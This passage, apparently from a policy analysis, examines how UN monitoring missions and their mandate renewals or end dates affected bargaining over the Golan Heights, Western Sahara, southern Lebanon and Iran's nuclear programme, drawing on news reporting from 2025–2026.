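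Israel also made the Golan harder to return. It annexed the territory in 1981, while it was preparing to remove its settlements from Sinai. In April 2026 the Israeli government reportedly approved a five-year, $334 million plan to attract thousands more families to the Golan (Security Council Report, *June 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026). UNDOF can confirm that the ceasefire line has not moved, but the population on the Israeli-held side is growing, which changes the status quo in Israel's favour.

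The leaders also wanted different things. Sadat wanted Sinai back and a close relationship with the United States, and he was willing to make a separate peace that other Arab governments condemned. Hafez al-Assad insisted on a full Israeli withdrawal and was much more reluctant to offer normal relations in return. Syria refused to attend the December 1973 peace conference in Geneva, where Egypt and Israel were both present.

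American mediators worked on both fronts, so mediation alone cannot account for the difference. Mediation achieved more where both leaders already saw an outcome they could accept. In Sinai, the United States could also make a withdrawal safer for Israel by offering early-warning stations and, later, a promise to provide a substitute if the United Nations did not supply a force. President Carter spent thirteen days at Camp David getting the Egyptian and Israeli leaders to agree, but President Clinton's comparable personal effort with Syria in 2000 failed.

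The fronts also affected each other. Once Egypt had made peace, Syria could no longer threaten Israel with a two-front war, and Israel had less reason to give up the Golan. The settlement in Sinai therefore contributed to the deadlock on the Golan. Comparing neighbouring fronts in the same war holds many factors constant, but it does not provide two independent tests.

### The buffer zone since December 2024

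After Bashar al-Assad's government fell on 8 December 2024, Israeli troops entered the buffer zone and took the Syrian side of Mount Hermon. According to Arab News' *345 Israeli violations documented in Southern Syria during November* (2026), Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said the 1974 agreement had "collapsed" and called the occupation temporary. Israel has since said it will hold the zone indefinitely, citing threats from southern Syria. It has about 11 positions there, and the research organisation ETANA estimates that it controls about 400 square kilometres, including land beyond the zone.

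UNDOF still reports breaches, and there is little doubt about what counts as one. A United Nations report from late 2025 treats any military presence in the area of separation other than UNDOF's as a violation. But the peacekeepers cannot make Israel leave, and they recorded 13 restrictions on their own movement between mid-November 2025 and mid-February 2026, some of them caused by Israeli roadblocks and gates.

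Both governments nevertheless support the force. The Security Council voted unanimously in June 2026 to renew its mandate until 31 December (United Nations, *10183rd Meeting (PM)*, 2026), and Israel's ambassador welcomed the extension (JNS, *UN force in Golan Heights gets six-month extension*). Syria's new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, has repeatedly reaffirmed the 1974 agreement. Israel probably values UNDOF because the force helps keep the area calm while Israel keeps its new positions, whereas Syria probably values it because each renewal confirms the line to which it wants Israel to return.

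The end of the comfortable freeze brought the two sides into direct talks, with American mediation, in 2025. In January 2026 they agreed in Paris to set up a communication channel under American supervision. This doesn't prove that pressure produces diplomacy, because Syria also had a new government with different aims, and the United States wanted to help it. More importantly, the parties are negotiating a new freeze, not a settlement of the underlying dispute. Foreign Minister Asaad al-Shaibani reportedly said in February that the talks concerned land occupied since December 2024 and excluded the Golan. Sharaa said in July that a security agreement could lead to a wider peace without compromising Syria's right to the Golan, according to Reuters' *Syria president tells Al Jazeera his country seeks security deal with Israel* (2026).

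Even that has proved difficult. Shaibani said in August that earlier negotiations had nearly produced a deal under which only United Nations forces would occupy the buffer zone (Reuters' *Syria says Israel security talks could resume soon despite ‘no trust’* (2026)). Arab News reports that the talks broke down after Israel struck a Syrian airbase on 18 August, but Syrian state media reported a high-level meeting in Jordan five days later (Dalatey's *Syria, Israel hold US-mediated talks to ease tensions, Syria news agency says* (2026)).

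In November, the researcher Elizabeth Tsurkov wrote in Haaretz that the parties had settled most of the terms but that Netanyahu insisted on keeping the occupied land, less than 1 per cent of Syria. According to Arab 48's summary of her analysis, the two Israelis who led the first year of negotiations favoured a deal. Tsurkov, who cited American sources involved in the talks, also found that Syrians living under the occupation were growing more hostile to Israel, which she believes has made a full peace less likely. On this evidence, delay is making the underlying dispute harder to settle, even while the parties remain close to agreement on security.

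By early December the talks had reportedly stalled, and the Security Council was preparing to vote on another renewal. On 4 December, gunfire slightly damaged an Israeli helicopter during an operation against six gunmen in southern Syria, and Syria urgently contacted Washington and other mediators (The Times of Israel's *Syria said to open urgent contacts with US, mediators* (2026)). If Israel accepted the terms that Shaibani described, its troops would leave the buffer zone and UNDOF would again be the only force there, but the two governments would still have to decide who owns the Golan.

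## Western Sahara and Lebanon: short renewals and an end date as pressure

The Security Council has renewed the Cyprus force so reliably that nobody worries when its mandate is about to expire. Renewal stopped being certain for two other old missions. MINURSO, the United Nations mission in Western Sahara, closed on 31 October 2026 after 35 years because the Council failed to renew its mandate. UNIFIL, the force in southern Lebanon, has served for 48 years and has to stop work on 31 December. American diplomats pushed for change in both places, which raised the chance that the monitor would leave (*q* in the earlier model). The two cases offer a rough test of whether parties bargain more seriously when they might lose their monitor.

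### A referendum without agreed voters

Morocco annexed Western Sahara in 1975, as Spain was giving up the colony. The Polisario Front, which represents the indigenous Sahrawi people and wants independence, fought Morocco until a ceasefire in 1991. By then, both sides had accepted a plan for a referendum in which Sahrawis would choose between independence and integration with Morocco. The Security Council sent MINURSO to watch the ceasefire and organise the vote, which has never taken place.

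The two sides could not agree on who could vote. Polisario wanted the voter list to stay close to the 1974 Spanish census, which had counted about 74,000 people. Morocco put forward more than 100,000 additional applicants, many of them living in Morocco, and said their families came from the territory. MINURSO began interviewing applicants in 1994 and stopped in 1996, when the parties deadlocked over several tribal groups. It resumed after James Baker, a former American secretary of state, brokered new rules in 1997. By early 2000 it had found about 86,000 of some 198,000 applicants eligible, and more than 130,000 people had appealed.

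Because the ballot offered only two options, the list of voters would largely decide the result. Each appeal was therefore in effect an argument about sovereignty, even though identifying voters looked like a technical job for a monitor. Similarly, if Upland and Lowland agreed to divide their water by population and asked the hydrologists to decide who counted as a Lowlander, those decisions would affect how much water each side got.

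In 2003 Baker instead proposed four or five years of self-government, followed by a referendum open to anyone who had lived in the territory since 1999, including Moroccan settlers. Polisario accepted, but Morocco refused to put independence on the ballot, even with an electorate whose makeup favoured Morocco. In 2007 it offered autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty.

While Baker was mediating, the Council often renewed MINURSO for only two or three months at a time. These short terms produced no settlement. The Council always renewed the mandate before it expired, so the parties had little reason to treat the end of a term as a deadline.

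### The six-month renewals of 2018 and 2019

By 2018 the Council was renewing the mission once a year. That April the United States, which drafts the resolutions on Western Sahara, persuaded the Council to cut the term to six months. John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, had worked on the dispute with Baker and long complained that the mission went on without a result. The Council approved further six-month terms in October 2018 and April 2019.

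Talks resumed in December 2018, when the United Nations envoy, the former German president Horst Köhler, brought Morocco, Polisario, Algeria and Mauritania to a round table in Geneva, the first such meeting in six years. They met there again in March 2019. Algeria's attendance was an achievement in its own right, because the country prefers to call itself an observer, although it is Polisario's main backer and hosts its refugee camps.

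The short mandates probably helped Köhler get everyone to meet, though he had been working towards this since his appointment in 2017, and American attention may have mattered more than the mandate's end date. Köhler resigned in May 2019, citing his health, less than a month after the third six-month renewal. The mission continued on a short mandate for five more months without another round table. Bolton left office in September, and the Council returned to a yearly term in October. The talks had therefore stopped before the longer term returned, and the reason was Köhler's departure.

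In November 2020, two weeks after another yearly renewal, Moroccan troops entered a buffer strip at Guerguerat to clear Sahrawi protesters from the road to Mauritania. Polisario declared the ceasefire over. It had kept the truce for 29 years without getting the referendum that was supposed to follow, and renewed fighting was a way to make Morocco suffer from the deadlock again.

Morocco could bear the renewed fighting. Most of the territory lies behind a long sand wall its army built in the 1980s, and The Standard's *Russia, US veto rival UN Western Sahara resolutions* (2026) describes the hostilities since 2020 as low-level. A month after the ceasefire collapsed, the United States recognised Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara as part of a deal in which Morocco restored relations with Israel. Polisario's bargaining position had worsened after it returned to war.

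### Resolution 2797 and the talks of 2026

On 31 October 2025 the Council renewed MINURSO for a year in Resolution 2797, by 11 votes to none. China, Pakistan and Russia abstained, and Algeria did not vote. The resolution made two changes, according to the United Nations' *With 11 Members Voting in Favour, 3 Abstaining, Security Council Adopts Resolution* (2025). The Council took Morocco's autonomy proposal as the basis for negotiations, commenting that "genuine autonomy could represent a most feasible outcome", and asked the Secretary-General to review the mission's future within six months, in light of how the talks had gone.

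Making a monitor's future depend on progress puts more precise pressure on the parties than a short mandate does, because they know what might save the mission or end it. But Moroccan officials could also see that the Council had moved towards Morocco's terms. Shortly before the vote, Polisario had submitted an expanded proposal of its own in a letter that the United Nations published. It still insisted on a referendum, but offered to negotiate close relations with Morocco if the voters chose independence.

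American officials and the United Nations envoy, Staffan de Mistura, chaired a meeting of the four delegations at the American embassy in Madrid in February 2026. It was the delegations' first meeting in person since 2019, according to Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Morocco brought a 40-page version of its three-page 2007 autonomy plan. According to El País' *Marruecos y el Polisario aceptan la hoja de ruta de EE UU* (2026), Moroccan and Sahrawi media reported that both sides had accepted an American roadmap towards a framework agreement in May. The two sides disagreed about whether a committee of experts should examine only the Moroccan plan or, as Polisario wanted, every possible solution.

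Negotiators could trade over some of the other disagreements. Morocco wanted to appoint the head of the regional government and Polisario wanted an election, according to the political scientist Khadija Mohsen-Finan, quoted in allAfrica's *Ce qu'il faut retenir de la réunion de Madrid*. They also differed over taxes and the territory's wealth. A second round in Washington later that month ended without an announced result. In RFI's *Nouveau round de négociations à Washington sous l'égide des États-Unis* (2026), the journalist Ignacio Cembrero said that the Moroccan plan allowed no Sahrawi flag or anthem, and that Rabat feared wide autonomy would encourage similar demands in other regions, such as the Rif.

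Much of this burst of activity has explanations other than the mission's uncertain future. De Mistura had asked Morocco for a more detailed plan in October 2024, a year before Resolution 2797, as he reminded reporters in UN News' *قرار مجلس الأمن 2797 يحدد إطار عمل للتفاوض ولا ينص على النتيجة* (2025). Washington provided the venues and pushed for speed, and Trump's adviser Massad Boulos had said in October 2025 that he could solve the dispute in 60 days. De Mistura himself took the optimists' view, welcoming the renewal because he thought the mission would provide the stability that negotiations needed.

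The parties met twice in February and then apparently not at all, although they should have met more often as the expiry date approached if it had been putting pressure on them. By May the war in the Middle East had taken Washington's attention, according to Africa Intelligence's *Negotiations over Western Sahara take a backseat to Middle East conflict* (2026), and Polisario had still not said clearly what it wanted from autonomy. Minval Politika, summarising a later Africa Intelligence report, wrote that American diplomats spent part of the summer courting a small Sahrawi movement willing to discuss the Moroccan plan. That put pressure only on Polisario. In October the parties were no closer and the Secretary-General's review was still unfinished, according to Perspectives Med's *Dossier saharien* (2026).

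### How MINURSO ended

On 30 October 2026 the United States asked the Council to end peacekeeping in Western Sahara on 30 April 2027 and replace it with a political mission that would no longer prepare for a referendum. The draft called autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty "the only feasible solution" to negotiate. Russia vetoed the draft and then proposed a plain one-year extension, but only three members voted for it and eleven abstained, as Lederer (2026) reported in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*. The mandate ran out the next day.

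The parties had a year's notice of the fixed end date, but they may not have believed in it. The Council had renewed the mission for decades, and in September Africa Intelligence still considered a quick closure unlikely. A quarrel between two permanent members closed the mission, and neither Morocco nor Polisario could have prevented that by making an offer. Western Sahara is therefore a fair test of short renewals, but it reveals little about how parties respond to a deadline they take seriously.

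The reactions show more clearly how each side valued the mission. Morocco's royal palace welcomed the mission's end. In a statement reproduced in KBC's *Morocco welcomes historic turning point for Moroccan Sahara* (2026), it called MINURSO "a tool for internationalizing the regional dispute", declared the United Nations' political process suspended, and said Morocco would keep to the ceasefire. Foreign Minister Nasser Bourita said Morocco had known that Russia would block the American draft and had seen a chance "to review certain rules of the game", according to *UN peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara ends after 35 years* (2026). Algeria expressed deep regret. Polisario, which had thanked Russia for its veto, said it was concerned about the deadlock in the Council.

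MINURSO had only 155 military personnel at the end, so Morocco did not need it for protection. The mission helped Polisario mostly in political ways. It had "referendum" in its title, and it kept the dispute on the Council's calendar through regular reports and briefings, which Morocco now calls unnecessary. Secretary-General Guterres replied that the mission's departure did not cancel the Sahrawis' right to self-determination, and he kept de Mistura in his post, according to allAfrica's *UN 'Stands Ready' to Keep Supporting Peace Efforts As Minurso Mission Ends*. Talks may yet resume, but the first effect of removing the monitor was that Morocco, which holds most of the territory, declared the negotiations suspended.

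### The interim force in Lebanon

The Security Council created UNIFIL as an interim force in 1978 to confirm that Israel had withdrawn from southern Lebanon after an invasion aimed at Palestinian fighters. Israel invaded again in 1982 and stayed until 2000, while the peacekeepers remained in the area. Hezbollah developed as a guerrilla force during the occupation, with Iranian support. After Israel and Hezbollah fought for a month in 2006, the Council enlarged UNIFIL from about 2,000 soldiers to a maximum of 15,000 and asked it to help the Lebanese army keep the south free of other armed groups.

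Several disputes underlie the one that UNIFIL monitors. Israel and Lebanon have no peace treaty and no agreed land border. The United Nations drew the Blue Line between them in 2000 to verify Israel's withdrawal. Lebanon is also divided over whether Hezbollah may keep its own army, and a settlement between the two governments would mean little if Hezbollah kept one.

The border was fairly quiet for 17 years after 2006, and Hezbollah used the time to arm. According to Ynetnews' *UNIFIL force to be disbanded after 50 years*, Israel's foreign ministry says that UNIFIL's reports missed the scale of this and gave "a false impression of stability". Its complaint is that the status quo was changing even though the border was calm. UNIFIL's commander, Major General Diodato Abagnara, answers that disarming Hezbollah was never his job. Neither account shows how much of the calm was due to UNIFIL. After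 2006 both Israel and Hezbollah had reason to expect another war would be very destructive, and each might have held back without any peacekeepers.

### A sea border agreed under the monitor

Israel and Lebanon did settle one part of their dispute while UNIFIL was in place. In October 2022, after years of American mediation, they agreed on a maritime boundary. Israel kept the Karish gas field, and Lebanon could explore the Qana prospect. Part of Qana lies on the Israeli side, so the operating company would pay Israel for its share. The delegations handed over the signed documents at UNIFIL's headquarters in the border town of Naqoura.

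Israel and Lebanon were under plenty of pressure to settle, but none of it came from the peacekeepers' mandate, which the Council had renewed for another year that August. Israel was about to start pumping gas from Karish, and Hezbollah had threatened to attack if pumping began before a deal. It had already sent drones towards the field in July. The Lebanese president's term was due to end on 31 October, and Israelis would vote on 1 November. Lebanon also badly needed money after its economy collapsed in 2019.

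The two governments had deadlines they believed in and something valuable to divide, and the presence of a standing monitor did not stop them from reaching an agreement. The monitor did not help them get much further, either. They left the land border unsettled, and a year later Hezbollah and Israel were at war.

### A final date for UNIFIL

Resolution 2790, which the Council passed unanimously on 28 August 2025, extended UNIFIL "for a final time" to 31 December 2026 and gave it a further year to withdraw. France had first proposed an ordinary one-year renewal that stated an intention to work towards UNIFIL's departure. The United States threatened a veto and insisted on a date, according to L'Orient Today's *UN Security Council renews Lebanon peacekeeping mission until end of 2026* (2025). The date mattered because a council that has renewed a mission for 47 years can easily postpone a departure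 it only intends. The American representative, Dorothy Shea, also said her government would not support another extension, which it could veto.

Governments gave different reasons for their positions on the renewal. Shea told the Council that conditions in Lebanon had changed enough for the country to take on more responsibility, according to *UN Security Council renews Lebanon peacekeeping mission 'for a final time'* in Khaleej Times. Israel called the force a failure. France and Italy feared that an early exit would leave a vacuum for Hezbollah to fill. Lebanon's delegate said UNIFIL was essential until there was a comprehensive solution, but President Joseph Aoun hoped the final year would be a firm deadline for restoring Lebanese control of the border.

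This was closer to a temporary monitor than anything in Western Sahara, with an end date that a veto power had promised to enforce. But the Council used the date to press the Lebanese state to become the only provider of security in the south. It did not tie the date to a border treaty or an Israeli withdrawal, although it repeated its call for Israel to withdraw.

Lebanon's government had already begun to change course before the vote on Resolution 2790 in August 2025. Israel had killed much of Hezbollah's leadership in the war of 2023 and 2024, and the ceasefire of November 2024 required the Lebanese army to dismantle the group's positions in the south. A new government took office in early 2025 promising to do so. Earlier in August, the cabinet told the army to draw up a disarmament plan. Hezbollah refused to disarm and warned of civil war. A deadline for UNIFIL could press the cabinet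 to act, but it gave Hezbollah no obvious reason to hand over its weapons.

In December 2025 Israel and Lebanon added civilian representatives to the military committee that oversaw the ceasefire. They did so three months after the Council set the end date, but Israel was then bombing Lebanon almost daily and Washington was pressing for direct talks. The agenda soon changed when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Hezbollah fired rockets at Israel in response, and Israel invaded Lebanon again in March.

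American mediators later secured a framework under which Israeli troops would leave in stages as the Lebanese authorities disarmed Hezbollah and deployed across the south. The two sides applied it in a few "pilot zones" before progress stalled, according to The Times of Israel's *UNIFIL confirms it will start leaving south Lebanon when mandate ends* (2026). If the approaching end of UNIFIL had been driving these talks, they should have sped up in the autumn. A simpler explanation is that Israel had taken land that Lebanon wanted back.

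### Where the withdrawal stands

In late November UNIFIL had about 7,500 peacekeepers, compared with some 10,500 in 2025. The force's spokeswoman attributed a cut of about a quarter to shortages across the United Nations budget, according to Shafaq News' *UNIFIL force in Lebanon shrinks 25% over budget cuts* (2025), so the end date did not cause most of the fall. About 1,000 soldiers are to leave each month from January, and the withdrawal should last until September 2027, according to UA.News' *UN mission in Lebanon to end peacekeeping operations on Dec. 31* (2026).

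UNIFIL has to return its positions to the Lebanese authorities, but most are in areas where Israeli forces are present and the Lebanese army is not. Some handovers may therefore take place only on paper. Israel occupies about 600 square kilometres of Lebanon, nearly 6 per cent of the country.

Nobody has decided what will follow UNIFIL. The Council asked for a report on the options by June 2026 and was still considering them in November. One option is to expand the small group of unarmed observers from the United Nations Truce Supervision Organization, which has been in the region since 1948. American officials have suggested civilians or private contractors, and Lebanon has rejected the contractors. Aoun and the French government still want UNIFIL's mandate extended, according to Outlook India's *UN Peacekeeping Force Plans To Exit Lebanon* (2026). Their request shows how hard it is to make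 a party give up hope of renewal, even five weeks before an end date the Council approved unanimously.

Mohammed Aoun, an olive farmer in the village of Halta, near the Israeli-occupied area, said he felt safer when he saw UNIFIL patrols, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. peacekeepers are preparing to leave southern Lebanon* (2026). He had lost the previous two harvests, and an Israeli drone was overhead on the first day of this one.

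### Whom a deadline pushes

The earlier model assumed that a party loses more from deadlock when the monitor leaves. Morocco and Israel evidently expected little or no extra loss from its departure. Suppose that in a period of deadlock Polisario loses 1 with a monitor and 5 without, while Morocco loses 1 either way. If the chance of departure rises from zero to one half, Polisario's expected loss rises from 1 to 3 and Morocco's stays at 1. If Morocco wants the monitor to leave, the threat lowers its expected loss and makes it more willing to wait.

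Israel's attitude to UNIFIL is similar. The peacekeepers recorded more than 7,500 Israeli air violations and nearly 2,500 ground violations in the year after the 2024 ceasefire. A senior Israeli military figure said the force harmed the army's freedom of action and should leave as soon as possible. Lebanon, which has a much weaker army and foreign troops on its land, wants the peacekeepers to stay as witnesses.

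A deadline in these conditions can still produce a settlement, but mainly by persuading the weaker side to accept the stronger side's terms. Polisario has not done so. Accepting autonomy would mean giving up the goal of independence, which it has fought for since the 1970s, and losing a few hundred observers and staff matters much less to it. In Lebanon, the government might well agree to Hezbollah's disarmament in exchange for an Israeli withdrawal, but it cannot make Hezbollah comply without risking a civil war.

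A party that holds the disputed territory can still be vulnerable to pressure from a short mandate. Israel held Sinai in 1975, when Egypt shortened UNEF II's mandate, but Egypt had a large army and had attacked two years earlier, so Israel would have been in more danger if the peacekeepers had left. Polisario poses no comparable threat to Morocco. Hezbollah did pose one to Israel, but it attacked in 2023 and again in 2026 with UNIFIL still in place, so its earlier restraint was not due to UNIFIL's presence.

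An outside government that wants the stronger side to compromise has to threaten something that side values more than the monitor. In 1975 President Ford did this by holding back new arms deals with Israel. In Western Sahara the United States recognised Morocco's claim in 2020, before any agreement, and so gave up one of the best rewards it could have offered for a compromise. In Lebanon it secured an end date for the monitor that Israel already wanted, without asking Israel to withdraw by that date.

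## Iran: permanent safeguards and a deal with expiry dates

Iran has been under permanent and temporary monitoring at the same time. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have had the right to inspect Iran's nuclear material since 1974, with no end date. A 2015 deal gave them extra powers, many of which were due to expire on fixed dates.

The underlying dispute is over uranium enrichment. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise its share of the isotope uranium-235. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to a few per cent and bombs need about 90 per cent, but the same machines can produce both. Iran says it wants fuel for reactors and has a right to make it. The United States and its allies fear that Iran wants a weapon, or at least the ability to build one quickly. The two sides have argued for more than twenty years over whether Iran may enrich uranium, how much,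 and until when.

### A monitor with no end date

Iran ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, which obliged it to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections. Its safeguards agreement, reproduced in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), sets out the details and remains in force for as long as Iran belongs to the treaty. Members can leave on three months' notice, but Iran has not done so.

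Inspectors work under this agreement for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that Iran does not divert nuclear material to weapons. Iran declares what it has, and inspectors check the accounts against their own measurements, using cameras and seals to help detect whether anybody has moved material between visits. The inspectors do not decide whether Iran should enrich uranium or how large a stock it may keep. The status quo could therefore move in the way described earlier, with Iran enriching more and more uranium without diverting any, while the inspectors correctly reported that it was all accounted for.

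Safeguards also differ from peacekeeping in their origin. Every treaty member without nuclear weapons has to accept them, so they came to Iran 28 years before the present dispute. The dispute began in August 2002, when an exile group revealed nuclear sites that Iran had hidden from the Agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). In practice, inspectors can visit only what a government has declared under the safeguards agreement alone. A supplement called the additional protocol gives them wider access. Iran signed it in 2003 and applied it until 2006, but never ratified it.

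### A six-month freeze, extended

Iran first agreed to suspend enrichment in October 2003, in a deal with France, Germany and Britain. Under a more detailed agreement in November 2004, the suspension was to last while the parties negotiated a long-term arrangement. In August 2005 Iran resumed converting uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. The Security Council later ordered it to stop enriching and imposed sanctions, but Iran continued.

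The second freeze had an end date. In November 2013 Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) signed a Joint Plan of Action. Under the text published by OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, the first step would last six months, "renewable by mutual consent", and the Agency would verify what Iran did. Iran halted its most sensitive work and allowed more inspections in return for modest sanctions relief, according to USIP's *Geneva Deal I*. The preamble, reproduced in Iran Watch's *Joint Plan of Action Signed in Geneva Between Iran and the P5+1* (2013), foresaw a final agreement lasting "for a period to be agreed upon", so Iran had secured the principle of an expiry date before anyone negotiated the dates.

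The freeze began in January 2014. The negotiators missed the July deadline and extended the talks to 24 November, then missed that deadline too and extended them to the end of June 2015. After several more extensions of a few days each, they reached agreement on 14 July. They let the talks run past 9 July even though, under an American law passed that spring, Congress would then have 60 days to review the deal instead of 30, which gave opponents longer to organise.

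The deadlines made both governments regularly reconsider whether the talks were worth continuing, at a time when many members of Congress wanted new sanctions. But they did not force an agreement by themselves, and each extension made another seem more likely.

A better explanation is that the freeze left both sides uncomfortable. Iran still faced most of the sanctions on its oil and banks, so it lost money every month. The six powers knew that Iran had kept thousands of centrifuges and could return to its most sensitive work if the talks failed. In terms of the earlier model, the monitored freeze made waiting less harmful, but not enough for either side to prefer it. The first freeze was more lopsided, because the Europeans already had the suspension they wanted while Iran waited for its reward. The comparison is only suggestive, since by 2013 Iran also had a new president and faced much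 heavier sanctions, and the United States was negotiating with it directly.

### What the 2015 deal postponed

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, agreed in July 2015, partly settled the dispute. The six powers accepted that Iran would enrich some uranium, which the Security Council had ordered it not to do. Iran accepted limits on how much it enriched and resumed applying the additional protocol. The Council's earlier demands and sanctions lapsed when the deal took effect in January 2016.

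The parties postponed the question of whether Iran could enrich uranium on an industrial scale. Most of the limits had expiry dates, and once these had all passed, the other governments were to treat Iran's programme like that of any other treaty member without nuclear weapons.

| Date | What was due to end |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | The Security Council's consideration of the issue, and the power to restore UN sanctions |
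| January 2026 | The limit of 5,060 working centrifuges, all of the oldest type |
| January 2031 | The caps on enrichment (3.67 per cent) and on the stockpile (300 kilograms), and the ban on making uranium metal |
| January 2036 | Monitoring of the production of key centrifuge parts |
| January 2041 | Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate |
| No date | The safeguards agreement |

The additional protocol had no expiry date either, and Iran was supposed to seek its ratification by October 2023. Some of the new monitoring would have filled gaps. The safeguards agreement, for example, does not cover mining or ore processing, where a secret programme might get its uranium.

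The most important limits would have ended before the monitoring did. From 2031, Iran could have built any number of centrifuges, though inspectors would still have been counting the parts.

### Did the expiry dates put off the dispute?

The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, made the critics' case to the US Congress in March 2015, arguing that nearly all the restrictions would lapse in about a decade and leave Iran free to build a huge enrichment industry that could quickly supply a bomb. President Obama defended the deal but conceded part of this. He said in a radio interview that April that the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb might shrink almost to zero by years 13 to 15.

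The critics' argument is strongest on the incentive to keep negotiating. Iran was to receive most of its sanctions relief early and more freedom to enrich later, so it had little reason to discuss a stricter successor deal in between. The expiry of a ceasefire mandate may put both armies in more danger, but the end of the enrichment limits would have favoured Iran, and the other governments would have had to offer something new to extend them.

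The deal's defenders answered that gaining time was valuable. The American government estimated that the limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year, and keep it there for at least a decade. Inspectors would learn more about the programme in the meantime, and a later Iranian government might have different aims. Iran would still not be allowed to build a bomb after a limit on centrifuges ended, because the treaty and the safeguards agreement would still apply. Above all, they doubted that Iran would ever sign permanent restrictions that other members of the treaty did not face.

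Whether the expiry dates gave away too much depends on whether Iran would have accepted permanent limits under more pressure. If not, the alternative to a dated agreement was no agreement. Later events favour the deal's defenders. President Trump left the deal in May 2018 and called its sunset provisions totally unacceptable. In November 2026, after years of sanctions and two wars, he was still seeking a "permanent" deal, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump seeks ‘permanent’ deal to block Iran’s nuclear ambitions*. But this is imperfect evidence of what Iran would have accepted in 2015, because the American withdrawal gave Iran a new reason to distrust any offer.

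### Inspectors as a bargaining chip

The inspectors did their job, but that did not save the deal. According to the Congressional Research Service, official reports from the Agency, the European Union and the remaining governments indicated that Iran was keeping its commitments until July 2019. Trump objected to the deal's terms, so favourable reports on Iran's compliance could not resolve his objection.

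After the United States restored its sanctions, Iran began to exceed the limits. The cap on its stockpile was supposed to last until 2031 but held for three and a half years. Critics had warned that Iran would be free to expand after fifteen years, and the American withdrawal brought that expansion forward by more than a decade.

In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the additional protocol and the deal's extra monitoring, but initially left the cameras in place. Under a temporary understanding of up to three months, which Iran and the Agency later extended by one month, the equipment would keep collecting data that the Agency could not see. Iran would hand over the data only if the deal came back into force, so other governments risked losing the record of several months of Iran's nuclear work if the talks failed. They did fail, and the Agency has since lost track of how many centrifuges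 Iran made, a gap it considers impossible to repair.

Iran also responded to criticism from the Agency's 35-nation Board of Governors by reducing access or increasing enrichment. After a critical resolution in June 2022, it had the Agency remove all the surveillance equipment installed under the deal. After another in November 2024, it announced that it would start many advanced centrifuges. Egypt had used its consent to peacekeepers similarly in 1975, when it was trying to recover land. Iran's tactic was riskier because losing the inspectors made its opponents more afraid of what it might be doing.

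This period offers the best evidence that monitoring made delay easier. Safeguards inspectors kept visiting Iran's declared enrichment plants and measured a stockpile that grew to more than 20 times the deal's limit. By June 2025 the stockpile included an estimated 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, that would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Britain, France and Germany formally complained of Iranian breaches in January 2020 but waited more than five years before moving to restore UN sanctions.

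Learning the size of the stockpile every few months may have made it easier for them to wait. They also had reason to be cautious, since Iran had threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty if they restored the sanctions. Iran remained under pressure despite the inspections, with severe American sanctions throughout and an attack on a centrifuge workshop in 2021, but there was no settlement.

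### The strikes and the last date for sanctions

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Iran announced a new enrichment plant the same day. Inspectors planned to visit the plant at Isfahan on 13 June but cancelled because Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States joined the attack just over a week later. By the end of the month the Agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran adopted a law suspending cooperation.

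The only one of the deal's expiry dates that came close to arriving while it still mattered was October 2025, when a power known as *snapback* was due to lapse. Snapback let any government still in the deal complain to the Security Council that Iran was in serious breach. The old UN sanctions would then return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that continued relief, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning.

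On 28 August, Britain, France and Germany used their power to restore sanctions, seven weeks before it would have expired. China and Russia proposed moving the expiry date to April 2026, with a possible further extension, but the Council did not agree. The sanctions returned on 27 September. Iran, China and Russia dispute that the three governments had the right to restore them.

The approaching date therefore ended years of hesitation, but it rushed the Europeans into using a threat that did not win the concessions they wanted from Iran. This also damaged the effort to bring the inspectors back. Earlier in September, Iran and the Agency had agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume, including at the bombed sites. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said at once that the agreement would hold only if nobody restored the sanctions or took other hostile action, according to Iranian state broadcaster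 Press TV's *Snapback sanctions, any hostile action will nullify Iran's new deal with IAEA* (2025). Iran declared the agreement dead on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution against Iran.

### Without inspectors

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the Agency stopped nearly all its remaining inspections. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war. Under the draft described in AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026), Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and Washington would waive sanctions without ending them permanently. Agency head Rafael Grossi said inspections would go ahead and that he was working on the arrangements, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But according to Araghchi, fighting resumed 15 days after the ceasefire.

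On 9 September, the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the move "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China can veto any new measures.

By mid-November inspectors had still not returned to any of the sites bombed in 2025. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). In a report of 13 November, the Agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, but did not claim to have evidence that it had. It suggested that Iran take "incremental steps" towards normal inspections, which might also help create the conditions for a wider agreement (Hürriyet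 Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). In June Grossi did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was. The Agency has never inspected the plant and was "increasingly concerned" about it (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

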